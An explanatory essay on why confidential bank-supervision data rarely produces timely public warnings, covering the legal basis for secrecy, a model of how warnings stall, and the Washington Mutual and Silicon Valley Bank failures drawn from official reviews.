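# Why confidential supervisory data has failed to produce timely public alarms

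## What confidential supervisory data is and why regulators keep it private

Some government agencies have the power to inspect private firms' internal records, such as a bank's loan files, a power plant's fault logs or a device maker's complaint records. Confidential supervisory information is what a regulator learns by examining a firm but may not, or does not, publish. The term comes from American banking, where examiners have worked in private for about two centuries. Aviation, nuclear power, medical devices and public health have similar arrangements, and AI developers have begun to report incidents to governments confidentially. After a disaster, it often turns out that someone in government had a warning. It is hard to establish why the warning did not reach the people at risk in time, and whether it would have helped them if it had.

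Banking is a good model because its rules are unusually explicit. Three federal agencies examine US banks: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks; the Federal Reserve, the central bank; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Each examination ends in a report. According to the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Bowman (2026), in *Modernizing supervision and regulation*, the report contains the examiners' observations, any supervisory findings (written demands that the bank fix a problem) and the bank's CAMELS rating. That rating is a score from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A poor rating can raise the bank's deposit insurance premiums and funding costs, and delay its applications to expand.

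Confidential supervisory information includes more than the examination report. The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (Code of Federal Regulations) define it to include whatever the Board creates or obtains in its supervisory, investigatory or enforcement work, and anything derived from that. The definition excludes documents that a bank prepares for its own business and keeps itself. The OCC (2026), in a proposal to loosen its own rules, gave the example of a business plan, where the bank may share the copy on its own computer but the copy held by examiners is confidential. Final enforcement orders, which are legally binding on the firm, are also excluded because the agencies must by law publish them. Outsiders can therefore see a bank's quarterly accounts and, if its problems become serious enough, an enforcement order, but not the supervisors' judgements in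 between.

Who may see it? A Federal Reserve System guide for small banks, Community Banking Connections' *Confidential Supervisory Information Disclosure Rules* (2013), listed the bank's directors, officers and employees, its parent company, and, with limits, its accountants and lawyers. Insurers, creditors, shareholders, customers, rating agencies and the general public had to ask the agency. The Federal Reserve has since let banks share with consultants and contractors too. Insurers had in fact tried to get in. In 2005 the Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS, in their *Interagency Advisory on the Confidentiality of the Supervisory Rating* (2005), reminded banks that they could not hand over their ratings to companies selling liability cover for directors, and told them to point the insurers to public accounts and published orders instead. (The OTS, since abolished, supervised savings banks.)

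### The legal basis

Peter Conti-Brown's 2019 Brookings essay, *The curse of confidential supervisory information*, lists three legal supports for this secrecy. They differ a good deal in strength.

The first is a criminal statute aimed at examiners, and it is narrower than its reputation suggests. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of information from a bank examination report* sets a fine or up to a year in prison for an examiner who discloses the names of borrowers or the collateral for their loans. The U.S. Code's *Trade Secrets Act* sets the same penalty for federal employees who disclose firms' confidential business information, and requires that they lose their jobs.

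The second support applies to everyone else, including bankers who want to talk about their own examination. The agencies have held that the information is government property, so disclosing it without authorisation may amount to theft under a general statute. Gannon, Steele and Tahyar traced this claim in *For Meaningful Reform to Take Root, Regulators Must Exit the Shadows* and found little basis for it. The agencies asserted in 1967, without explanation, that examination reports were their property, and the OCC added a reference to the theft statute in 1974. In 2020 the Supreme Court, in *Kelly v. United States*, distinguished the government's role as regulator from its role as property owner. Prosecutors afterwards dropped a case against an FDIC employee who had copied banks' confidential resolution plans. The OCC's 2026 proposal would delete the reference to criminal penalties, though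 the agency would keep its civil powers and could still refer an extraordinary case to prosecutors.

The third is the strongest. Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request federal records, allows agencies to withhold material "contained in or related to" examination, operating or condition reports. Courts have read it broadly. In *Leopold v. DOJ*, a federal court in Washington sided with the Justice Department, which had cited this exemption among others to withhold an entire thousand-page monitor's report on the bank HSBC.

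These rules bind bankers and individual examiners much more tightly than they bind the agency. The Federal Reserve's regulation allows the Board to disclose nonpublic information when necessary or appropriate to its work. Tahyar (2018) pointed out in *Are Banking Regulators Special?* that the Comptroller may publish an examination if a national bank's response does not satisfy him. So when a bank supervisor stays silent about a danger, the agency usually had some legal room to speak.

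### Where the information comes from

Regulators learn things in three ways, and the case for secrecy is not equally good for each.

Mandatory reports have a legal trigger and deadline, so regulators hear even from firms that would rather say nothing. US banks, for instance, must tell their regulators of a serious data breach within 36 hours (Pape 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*). But the firm usually judges first whether an event must be reported, and it has no reason to write more than the form requires.

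Voluntary reports cover what no law requires anyone to reveal, especially near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. People send these reports only if they trust the recipient, so aviation gives those who report some immunity. Firms also like to share information confidentially. According to *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (Pape, 2026), banking groups asked the Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026 to drop its rule on public disclosure of breaches, and around the same time asked Congress to keep a law that protects confidential sharing of threats.

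A regulator's own analysis, such as a CAMELS rating or an estimate of the chance of another crash, is the agency's opinion, based partly on information from firms. Publishing it may hurt the firm, and may embarrass the agency if the analysis proves wrong, but need not expose anyone who came forward in confidence.

### Five reasons for secrecy, and the replies

The oldest reason for keeping supervisory data private is to prevent bank runs. A bank lends out most of the money it takes in, so it cannot repay every depositor at once, and a rumour can make even a sound bank fail. Tahyar traced the secrecy of bank examinations to an era of frequent panics, when spreading false rumours about a bank became a crime. The Department of Justice's guide to the freedom-of-information law still gives preventing "unwarranted runs on banks" as the main purpose that courts find in Exemption 8. The counterargument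 is that secrecy became customary before federal deposit insurance gave most small depositors a reason to leave their money in the bank, and that researchers have tested how publication affects banks.

Confidentiality is also meant to protect candour. The OCC argues that examiners will soften their criticism and bankers will volunteer less if either expects their exchanges to become public.

is how a blunt criticism starts; an examiner who expects an audience writes that management may wish to consider. The reply is that candour does not need permanent secrecy, and Conti-Brown proposed releasing everything after a lag, as the Federal Reserve already does after five years with its deliberations on interest rates.

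Firms also hand over trade secrets, and even critics such as Gannon and colleagues accept that these deserve protection, but an alarm needs to name the danger, not the process behind it. Examination files also contain private information about borrowers and bank staff, which an agency can black out. Security has become a separate reason for secrecy. In July 2026 the bank regulators said they would limit the sending and storage of highly sensitive examination data and rely more on on-site reviews (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). Bowman argues, however, that the secrecy rules also stop banks from warning one another about fraud and cyberattacks.

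Critics suspect that secrecy also protects the supervisors, a sixth reason that no agency offers. Several of these critics are bank lawyers with an interest in the matter, though Steele, a former Treasury official, usually disagrees with his two co-authors. The reforms under consideration in 2026 mostly serve banks' business needs. Both the OCC's plan and the FDIC's *Disclosure of Information* (2026) would let banks show confidential findings to merger partners and service providers under confidentiality agreements, but depositors would learn nothing new about a bank's present condition.

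### From signal to alarm

Between a sign of danger and a warning that people can use lie five steps, and a warning can die at any of them.

1. Collect. The agency obtains the signal. This fails when no rule asks for it, or when the people who know are afraid to report.
2. Interpret. Someone reads the signal and sees what it means. Bowman says that regulators often do not review the data that banks submit.
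3. Escalate. Staff pass the warning up to someone with the power to act on it. It can stall with a manager who wants more evidence, or lose its urgency in each summary.
4. Act privately. The agency takes a step on the warning without telling the public, such as a supervisory finding or a confidential agreement that limits what the firm may do. The firm may comply, stall or argue.
5. Tell the public. The authority issues a public alarm: a statement, specific enough to act on, that tells those at risk of the danger.

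The order can vary, since an agency facing an outbreak may have to speak publicly before it has finished interpreting the evidence. The fifth step is also not always the goal. If a bank raises new capital because examiners privately insisted on it, the danger has passed and nobody outside needed to know. Silence is a failure only when private action did not work, or could not work in time, and the people at risk could have acted on the information.

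### A hundred flags

An example with invented numbers shows why an agency with good information may still hesitate. Of 5,000 banks, 20 will fail within a year if nothing changes. Supervisors flag 100 banks as in danger, and they are right about 18.

| | Will fail | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 4,898 | 4,900 |
| Total | 20 | 4,980 | 5,000 |

This screen catches 90% of the failing banks and wrongly flags fewer than 2% of the sound ones. But 82 of its 100 flags are wrong, because sound banks outnumber failing ones by 249 to 1.

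Suppose the agency publishes all 100 names, and one in ten of the 82 sound banks then loses so many deposits that it collapses. Publication has destroyed about eight healthy banks, and the other 74 pay more to borrow. The list also falsely reassures customers of the two failing banks that are not on it. If the agency keeps the list private, the 18 failing banks on it go on taking money from large depositors, lenders and investors who would have stayed away had they known.

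If outsiders could avoid a loss of L at each failing bank, and wrongly naming a sound bank does harm C, publishing is worthwhile when 18 × L exceeds 82 × C, or when L is more than about 4.6 times C. This is a close call for banks, partly because some of the gain is only a transfer from the depositors who stay, or from the insurance fund, to those who withdraw first. A warning about a faulty aircraft is easier to justify because passengers who stay home don't shift their losses to anyone else, and L includes lives.

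Private action by supervisors changes this calculation. Suppose they re-examine all 100 banks, clear 70 of the sound ones, and press the failing ones hard enough to save 12. That leaves 18 flagged banks, six of which are failing. With one flag in three now correct, publishing does more good than harm if L is more than twice C. Waiting has made the list more accurate, but it has also left customers of those six banks less time to act.

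### The warnings that leave no trace

In the same hypothetical year, private pressure saves 12 of the 18 flagged banks that would otherwise have failed. The other six fail, as do two that nobody flagged. Investigators who review the eight failed banks' files find that supervisors privately warned six of them, to no effect. Private action looks useless because the files on the 12 rescued banks remain confidential. The 82 false flags are also hidden, so the six accurate ones look, in hindsight, impossible to miss.

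This is selection bias, and it affects nearly everything outsiders know about confidential warnings. It also protects the agencies, which can point to successes that nobody can check. Gannon and colleagues complain that supervisors' successes stay as hidden as their mistakes. Conti-Brown reported that the regulators' lawyers had refused to give scholars records more than a century old, and that officials had deliberately destroyed other records.

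The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, concluded in *Application and Modification of Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act* that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the harm once a bank has closed. That is sensible for any single bank, but a rule limited to closed banks would keep the files on rescued banks secret. The OCC's 2026 proposal would do better, since it would generally release records after 25 years whether or not the bank survived. Files on the banks that survived the 2008 crisis would then begin to open in 2033.

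## Washington Mutual and US bank supervision before 2008

Two inquiries gained access to supervisors' confidential files on Washington Mutual (WaMu) within two years of its failure. The Seattle savings bank had more than $300 billion in assets and over 2,300 branches when its regulator closed it on 25 September 2008, and no bigger American bank had ever failed. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) draws on examination reports and emails that the subcommittee subpoenaed from the bank and both of its federal supervisors. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010) covers much of the same material. Inspectors general are watchdogs inside US agencies, so these two were evaluating their own agencies.

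The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a Treasury bureau, examined savings banks, or thrifts, and set WaMu's CAMELS rating. The FDIC, as insurer, assigned one full-time examiner to WaMu and graded the bank's risk to the insurance fund every quarter on a confidential scale from A (low concern) to E (serious concern).

### What the examiners wrote

In 2005 WaMu's managers decided to move from ordinary fixed-rate mortgages to riskier loans with higher margins. The bank estimated that it gained 1.5% on the sale of a subprime loan (a loan to a borrower with a poor credit record), compared with 0.19% on a fixed-rate loan. Its biggest product was the option adjustable-rate mortgage, which let borrowers choose each month how much to pay. The minimum payment often didn't cover the interest, and the bank added the difference to the debt. At the end of 2007 these mortgages made up 47% of the home loans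 on WaMu's books, and the debt was growing on 84% of them by value. In 73% of cases the bank had accepted the borrower's stated income without checking it.

OTS examiners were already criticizing the bank's lending before it adopted the new strategy. In 2003 and 2004 they judged its checks on home loans less than satisfactory, and in 2004 they attributed this partly to a sales culture focused on market share. WaMu's own quality reviewers had found an error rate of 29% in loans from outside brokers, against the bank's limit of 8%. In their 2005 examination report, the examiners wrote that the deficiencies, "if left unchecked, could erode the credit quality of the portfolio", and worried that the housing market was "masking potentially higher credit risk".

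In 2006 and 2007, examiners from the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) were less worried about ordinary mortgages at Washington Mutual (WaMu), but found that its subprime affiliate, Long Beach, was still miscalculating borrowers' debts and accepting doubtful income claims. In 2007 they also noted that 14 employees were overseeing more than 34,000 brokers. WaMu made almost $618 billion in home loans from 2005 to 2007, while the OTS kept repeating its findings.

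The Senate subcommittee reported that examiners had logged over 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual. That figure is still repeated, but it is too high by the examiners' own scale. The inspectors general counted 545 findings on safety and soundness between 2003 and 2008. Examiners classed 67 of these as criticisms, the most serious grade, which required a written response. Another 380 were recommendations, and 96 were observations, meaning weaknesses that did not concern the regulator but that the bank might want to fix. Two had no grade. Excluding 2003, there were 397 findings, of which 42 were criticisms.

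The yearly figures are more troubling than the total.

| Examination | OTS examiner hours | Criticisms | CAMELS rating | FDIC's private grade at mid-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 17,825 | 25 | 2 | B |
| 2004 | 22,838 | 11 | 2 | B/C |
| 2005 | 29,545 | 11 | 2 | B/C |
| 2006 | 30,784 | 3 | 2 | B/C |
| 2007 | 31,521 | 1 | 2 | C |
| 2008 | 31,273 | 16 | 3, then 4 | E |

The OTS spent 77% more hours on Washington Mutual in 2007 than in 2003 but issued one criticism, down from 25. The hours include work on computer systems and consumer rules, which the criticisms do not cover. In 2008 the agency faulted the bank's board and managers for leaving problems from earlier examinations unsolved, so it is more likely that examiners had got used to these problems than that the bank had improved.

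### The last year

WaMu lost about $1 billion in the last quarter of 2007 and about the same in the first quarter of 2008. On 27 February 2008 the OTS lowered its rating from 2 ("fundamentally sound") to 3 and asked its board to pass a resolution to deal with the causes of the downgrade. In April a group of investors led by the Texas Pacific Group put $7 billion into the bank's parent company. WaMu lost $3.2 billion in the second quarter.

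The FDIC now thought even a rating of 3 was too generous. After the mortgage lender Countrywide nearly collapsed in 2007, the FDIC's chairman had asked for a model of how much capital a bank would need to absorb future losses, and the model estimated that WaMu needed an extra $5 billion. The OTS thought the model's assumptions were faulty and the bank had enough capital. The disagreement first appears in the files in an email of 8 May. On 11 August, FDIC regional officials sent the OTS a memorandum arguing for a 4, the rating for unsafe and unsound conditions. The regional offices held talks on 28 August but did not reach agreement.

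On 8 September the FDIC's head of supervision raised the matter with the chief operating officer of the OTS, who replied that the regional staff should finish their part of the procedure first. Two days later the FDIC bypassed the OTS and told WaMu's new chief executive that it planned to rate the bank 4. Both agencies argued their cases before the FDIC's board on 16 September. The OTS accepted the 4 rating on 18 September, seven days before WaMu failed.

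The ratings dispute was still going on in July when IndyMac, another large savings bank under the OTS, failed and WaMu's depositors began withdrawing money. The Federal Home Loan Bank of San Francisco, which lends to banks in the region, started to cap WaMu's borrowing. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September, and over the next eight days WaMu's customers took out $16.7 billion more than they put in, roughly 9% of its deposits. The OTS closed the bank on 25 September, and the FDIC sold it the same day to JPMorgan Chase for $1.89 billion.

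The sale spared the insurance fund any loss. The FDIC had estimated that liquidating WaMu would cost about $41.5 billion, more than the fund held. The OTS responded to the inquiries by saying that the failure had cost the fund nothing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators did little to halt reckless practices at WaMu* (2010). That is true, but it leaves out the shareholders and the borrowers, whose monthly payments WaMu expected to rise by 60% on average once the introductory terms ran out.

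Confidentiality did not prevent the run either. In 2008, the press reported that federal regulators were taking action against the bank while the OTS was still considering an informal step that it did not intend to announce. Customers therefore heard a roughly accurate rumour and had no official account to compare it with.

### The bank's promises

Each year the OTS told WaMu to fix problems, WaMu agreed, and the OTS accepted its assurances. The agency kept no list of its own showing which findings the bank had addressed and relied on WaMu's tracking system instead. OTS staff told the inspectors general that examiners checked this system and signed off on each item, but only three of the eight status reports the inspectors reviewed had any sign-offs. The inspectors then asked the OTS about 39 criticisms that still seemed to be open. Sixteen dated from 2008, and WaMu had resolved none of these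 when it failed. The OTS found some evidence that another 16 had been closed, half of it in handwritten notes. For the remaining seven, it either had no evidence or said that a newer finding on the same subject had replaced them.

When examiners found serious problems in a business line, WaMu often delayed further action by replacing the manager and asking the OTS to give the new one a chance. At least 18% of examiners' criticisms from 2003 to 2006 were repeats. The true share may be higher, because WaMu stopped marking repeats in its system in 2006.

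The board resolution of March 2008 was no tougher. WaMu's own head of regulatory relations drafted it, and it addressed the immediate need for cash and capital but not the lending problems that examiners had raised for years. Two senior officials in the OTS's western region objected that it required no specific corrections and that the bank had broken such promises before, but their director approved it.

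In June the OTS moved on to a memorandum of understanding, a written but informal agreement. WaMu's chief executive pressed for delay. The OTS then dropped a clause requiring an outside consultant to review the board's oversight, at the request of WaMu's managers. The two sides agreed on the terms by 25 August, and the OTS signed on 7 September, 18 days before the bank failed.

Both measures were private actions. A formal enforcement order would have been public, so investors and large depositors would have learned that the regulator considered WaMu's lending unsafe. The agency's own policy called for formal action against banks that failed to keep their commitments. The one order it published against WaMu in these years, in October 2007, concerned controls on money laundering.

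The inspectors general thought forceful action by supervisors in 2006 or 2007 might have pushed Washington Mutual's board to limit the bank's losses, though they acknowledged that this was speculation. By 2008 the bad loans were already on the books, and an enforcement order would mainly have prompted depositors to withdraw their money.

### Fees

The OTS was funded by fees from the thrifts it supervised. WaMu, the largest of them, paid 12% to 15% of the total from 2003 to 2008. The industry paid $267 million in 2008, so WaMu's share that year was between $32 million and $40 million. The agency's director called the bank "my largest constituent" in an email that the Senate subcommittee published. According to the subcommittee, managers who treated banks as constituents demoralised examiners.

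WaMu's regulator had a motive to be lenient because it would lose an eighth of its income if the bank switched to another agency, and the email shows that its director felt some loyalty to the bank. Fees can't be the whole explanation, though, because the FDIC did not depend on WaMu in this way and also accepted the 2 rating every year until 2008.

### The second regulator

Washington Mutual had two regulators, but the FDIC, which might have acted when the OTS didn't, needed the OTS's permission to send in anyone beyond its one resident examiner. Under a 2002 agreement between the agencies, the FDIC had to show either that the bank posed a "heightened risk", which meant too little capital or a CAMELS rating of 3 or worse, or that its condition was deteriorating. The inspectors general called this logic circular, because the FDIC had to prove that a bank was risky before it could look for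 the evidence.

The FDIC asked for access to WaMu every year from 2005 to 2008. In 2005 the OTS agreed but kept the FDIC out of Long Beach, arguing that the subprime lender then belonged to WaMu's parent company and not to the bank. In September 2006 the OTS refused the whole request. Internal emails show that OTS officials read the agreement between the agencies as barring the FDIC, except in rare cases, from banks with a rating of 1 or 2. The OTS relented two months later, after the dispute had reached both agencies' head offices. In 2007 it let the FDIC in but withheld the files on home loans. The FDIC wanted those files to check whether WaMu was following new federal guidance on risky mortgages, a question the OTS did not plan to examine itself.

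The Senate subcommittee rightly emphasized this obstruction of the FDIC's access, since the loan files held the best evidence of the danger. But the FDIC got some access every year and did not challenge the rating until mid-2008. Its examiners explained that the loans were still performing and that nobody could have foreseen such a steep fall in house prices.

The FDIC also had legal power to act against WaMu on its own. To use it, officials had to send the OTS a formal recommendation, wait 60 days, and then win a vote of the FDIC's board, on which the OTS director sat. An exception for emergencies also required the board's consent. In the summer of 2008, FDIC officials briefly considered acting on their own but decided that persuading the OTS to lower its rating of WaMu would be easier.

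### Ratings that followed profits

When the inspectors general asked OTS examiners why they had not lowered their rating of WaMu's loans sooner, the examiners said that the bank was making money and borrowers were paying, so a lower rating would have been hard to justify. Under the agency's handbook, however, profits and a lack of recent losses were not enough to justify a good rating for a bank with high exposure to bad loans. All the federal bank regulators had changed the rating system in 1996 to make this clear. The FDIC's *Crisis and Response* explains that under the new rules a profitable bank with plenty of capital could still get a 3 if its controls were weak.

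In a housing boom, a lender's profits are a poor guide to the quality of its mortgages. Borrowers who can't afford their loans can refinance or sell the house at a gain, so almost nobody defaults. The lender also books unpaid interest as income, and WaMu reported $1.07 billion of it in 2006. The losses appear only when prices stop rising, after the bank has made several more years of loans.

In September 2007 the OTS gave WaMu a score of 1 for liquidity, the bank's ability to pay out cash on demand. That was the best possible score, but a year later WaMu was running out of money.

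WaMu's overall rating of 2 kept other safeguards from taking effect. It was the justification for keeping the FDIC's examiners out, and it determined the price of WaMu's deposit insurance. The FDIC lowered its own grade for WaMu from B to B/C in 2004 and to C in 2007, but premiums were not based on that grade. WaMu paid nothing from 2003 to 2006, when the law exempted banks in the best risk category, and then used a credit from Congress to avoid most of what it owed in 2007 and 2008. The legal restrictions that apply automatically to weak banks never took effect because they depend on capital, and WaMu was officially "well capitalized" on the day it closed.

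The law barred outsiders from seeing Washington Mutual's CAMELS rating in 2006, but it would not have helped them, because it indicated that the bank was fundamentally sound. They would have learned much more from the text of the 2005 examination report.

### Beyond one bank

Ratings looked healthy across the industry, not only at the OTS. According to the FDIC, only 50 of 8,681 insured banks had a rating of 4 or 5 at the end of 2006. For 2006 as a whole, the share was about half of one percent, the lowest since the series began in 1980. No insured bank had failed since the middle of 2004, but almost 500 failed between 2008 and 2013.

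Well before WaMu took up subprime lending on a large scale, supervisors had evidence that it could cause banks to fail. In 2000 the FDIC estimated that about 140 banks had large subprime businesses. They were just over 1% of all banks but nearly 20% of those with a rating of 4 or 5, and such banks accounted for 8 of the 22 failures between 1997 and September 2001.

Richard Spillenkothen ran banking supervision at the Federal Reserve from 1991 to 2006. In a 2010 paper for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, he wrote that Fed supervisors understood they might be seen as heavy-handed, or as obstructing lending, if they acted forcefully against a bank before its weak management had hurt its results. His account is partly a defence of his own staff, but it fits the WaMu files, where examiners at a different agency found it hard to downgrade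 a bank that was making money.

### Whether supervisors see trouble coming

Studying only failed banks can't show how well supervisors normally do, but researchers inside the Federal Reserve System have access to all the confidential ratings. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses the examinations of every US commercial bank from 2000 to 2023, including those that survived.

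They found that a bad CAMELS rating strongly predicts that a bank will fail within a year. Supervisors also behave as if they know. In the run-up to a failure, examinations more than double in frequency and length. Banks, especially troubled ones, often correct their published accounts just after an examination, and these corrections can explain up to half of the fall in a failing bank's capital over its last five years. So the complaint that supervisors simply miss failing banks is wrong, at least for commercial banks in their final year. (WaMu, as a savings bank, was not in the data.)

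Some of that accuracy comes from the supervisors' own power, since they usually decide when a failing bank closes. A rating of 5 followed by a closure therefore partly reflects what the supervisors were about to do themselves. A year is also short notice. A warning that arrives when the bad loans are already on the books can limit the damage from a failure, but it can't stop the bank from making them. At WaMu, a useful early warning would have had to come in about 2005.

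Public signs of trouble often come late as well. Federal agencies had taken public enforcement action against more than 80% of the banks that failed in those years, but also against 35% of the banks that did not fail. Because far more banks survived than failed, most banks under such an order did not fail, and an outsider could not have learned much from the order alone.

The study uses a natural experiment to examine the effects of tougher supervision. At some banks, federal and state examiners take turns leading the examination, and federal examiners tend to give worse ratings for the same finances. Which of them led as the 2008 crisis began was close to random, but it mattered for years because overstretched agencies concentrated on banks they had already marked as troubled. Correia and colleagues could therefore compare similar banks whose first crisis examiners differed in strictness.

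Banks with stricter examiners admitted more losses and paid out less in dividends. Their chance of failing during the crisis was 3.2 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 3.4%. They also closed about a year sooner, and their failures cost the insurance fund about 9% less relative to assets. The extra failures were mostly at banks with heavy exposure to housing, which the researchers believe looser supervisors would have let stay open. However, strictly supervised banks also cut their lending, including to businesses that were unlikely to default.

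This result is directly relevant to WaMu. Federal and state examiners had much the same information about similar banks, and the outcome depended on how willing they were to act on it. Better forecasting would not have closed that gap.

A second study, *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), examines how much the private ratings contain that outsiders could not work out for themselves. It covers 25,245 Federal Reserve ratings of 2,593 bank holding companies, the parent firms that own banks, between 2005 and 2023. A model that predicted each rating from the company's accounts, market prices and previous ratings explained 70% to 80% of the variation. Previous ratings are confidential too, so predictions from public data alone would have explained less.

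The researchers treat the rest as a mixture of private information and personal judgement. Examiners' grades differed more from the model when they visited in person, when their office was near the bank, and when the company was not publicly traded, as one would expect if they were learning things others could not see. The effects are small, around three hundredths of a grade. Some examiners were also consistently harsher than others.

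When a company received a rating one grade tougher than the model predicted, its assets shrank by 5.9% and its capital ratio rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. When the rating was more lenient than predicted, more of the company's loans later went bad. Supervisors can therefore change what a bank does without a public alarm, provided they are willing to give it a bad rating.

That willingness varied with the financial cycle. Ratings were most lenient during the crisis, when examiners' grades for companies were on average more than a quarter of a grade better than the model's. They were strictest in 2014, after Congress had rewritten the rules. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that leniency had returned by the time the next large banks failed, in 2023.

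## Silicon Valley Bank and the evidence on publishing supervisors' findings

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), of Santa Clara, California, failed on 10 March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve, which had supervised the bank jointly with a state agency, published a review of its own supervision the next month. With the review it released more than two dozen confidential documents about the bank, according to California's credit union league, CCUL. SVB is therefore a rare case in which anyone can compare the examiners' private criticisms with the bank's public accounts from the same months, and ask whether publishing the criticisms earlier would have helped.

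The bank served technology and life-science start-ups and the venture capital funds behind them. These clients raised a lot of money while interest rates were very low, and SVB tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the money into government-backed bonds, most of which would not mature for ten years or more. Such bonds almost never default, but their price falls when interest rates rise, because buyers can get a better return elsewhere. In 2022 rates rose quickly. Venture funding also fell sharply, so clients drew down their deposits while the bonds SVB might have to sell to repay them were losing value.

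### Thirty-one findings

SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review. Twelve required immediate action. The dated list of findings that the Federal Reserve published gives less reason than the total to think supervisors saw the failure coming. Thirteen findings concerned computer systems and data, such as who could log in to which systems, while six concerned liquidity and only one concerned interest rates.

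Supervisors correctly identified weaknesses in SVB's liquidity management 16 months before depositors ran. A new and larger team had taken over in 2021, and on 2 November that year it told SVB that its internal stress test, a calculation of whether it would have enough cash in a crisis, rested on unsuitable assumptions. The bank had not worked out which depositors were likely to leave, and its emergency plan relied on unrealistic sources of funding. But the examiners treated these as faults in how SVB managed its cash and did not conclude that it might have too little. SVB's liquidity score had been 1, the best possible, since 2017. WaMu's score was also 1 a year before that bank failed. In August 2022 supervisors lowered SVB's score to 2, which is still satisfactory.

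By then SVB had rebuilt its stress test, and the new version showed a shortfall. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the review, the shortfall was roughly $18 billion over 30 days at the end of August and $23 billion over 90 days at the end of September. Both the bank and its supervisors called the 30-day shortfall "operational", meaning that SVB owned enough bonds but had not arranged to turn them into cash quickly. The 30-day shortfall was also an apparent breach of federal rules. In October the bank changed its assumptions, which reduced its projected cash needs by about $13 billion. Supervisors knew of the change and planned to assess it in a 2023 review.

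SVB treated its interest-rate risk in much the same way. One estimate of how far the bank's value would fall if rates moved had exceeded the bank's limit on and off since 2017. In April 2022 managers assumed that deposits would stay longer, which reduced the excess without any change to the bonds. They were also removing the hedges that would have protected the bank's income against rising rates.

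Examiners noticed in 2020, 2021 and 2022 that SVB had exceeded its interest-rate risk limits, but raised this only as advice or spoken remarks. Often a single examiner had two or three weeks to cover interest rates and several other subjects. The new team considered fully examining interest-rate risk in 2022 but postponed this to the third quarter of 2023. It made its only formal finding on interest-rate risk on 15 November 2022, after SVB's model had predicted rising interest income while actual income was falling. It also planned to downgrade the bank's market-risk rating from 2 to 3, but SVB failed before the letter announcing the change went out.

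### A memorandum in draft

The new supervisors doubted SVB's management by the autumn of 2021 and considered rating its governance "Deficient-1". They and their colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington decided that they lacked enough evidence for that rating, partly because the previous team had judged the bank satisfactory only months earlier. Board staff let them delay the rating by six months to gather more. In May 2022 the supervisors issued three urgent findings, on SVB's board, risk management and internal auditors, and in August they lowered its overall CAMELS rating from 2 to 3, the bank's first downgrade since at least 2017.

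Under the Federal Reserve's rules, the poor governance rating created a presumption that supervisors would follow up with an informal enforcement action. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which oversaw SVB day to day, began drafting a memorandum of understanding, the same kind of private agreement that the OTS had negotiated with Washington Mutual in 2008. The San Francisco Fed's staff, the Board's supervisors and lawyers, and the state regulator all took part in the drafting. They also paused to consider whether upcoming examinations would give them more to include. After more than seven months, the memorandum was still a draft and was about to go back to the state for more comments when SVB failed.

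Staff told the reviewers that under the Board's previous head of supervision they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. In 2021 they told SVB to expect a memorandum about its computer systems, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. No written policy required any of this. The Federal Reserve concedes that the effect of this pressure on SVB is hard to judge, and Michael Barr, who led the review, had reason to emphasize the pressure, since he took office only in July 2022. But the delays are documented, whatever their cause. Board staff also graded the San Francisco supervisors' large-bank programme "Strong" for 2022 and praised the "superior ability" of the SVB team.

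The warning reached people with the power to act. On 1 December 2022 the supervisory team sent senior officials in San Francisco and Washington a memorandum on how SVB would cope with a recession. The team reported that clients had already withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, and that selling the bank's bonds to cover more withdrawals would mean large losses. On 14 February 2023 a staff presentation to the Board named SVB as an example of a large firm with "significant safety and soundness risks". In the sequence from signal to alarm, the evidence passed through collection, interpretation and escalation, with some delay at each, then stalled at private action.

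### Forty billion dollars in a day

On 8 March 2023 SVB tried to reassure investors by announcing that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and would try to raise $2.25 billion from them. Silvergate, another California lender, said the same day that it would close. The next day SVB's depositors, many of whom knew one another through their investors, withdrew more than $40 billion. The bank expected to lose over $100 billion more on 10 March, which would have brought the total to about 85% of its deposits. The state regulator closed it that morning. By the Federal Reserve's count, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion of deposits over 16 days.

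SVB had not tested its access to the Federal Reserve's emergency loans in 2022, and could not move its bonds quickly enough to borrow against them. The Federal Reserve thinks better preparation would probably have made the failure more orderly but would not have prevented it. The run was so fast that a public alarm during it would have helped only the first few people to read it, so publication would have had to come months earlier to be useful.

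### What the accounts already showed

At the end of 2022, about 94% of SVB's deposits exceeded the insurance limit, compared with 41% at other large banks. Both figures come from banks' public filings, which also showed the losses on SVB's bonds. Accounting rules let a bank value bonds at what it paid for them if it intends to hold them to maturity, provided that it also discloses their market value. The accountants' body ICAEW pointed out that SVB's balance sheet did this. It listed $91 billion of such bonds and showed that their market value was $15 billion lower, a loss nearly equal to the bank's $16 billion of equity.

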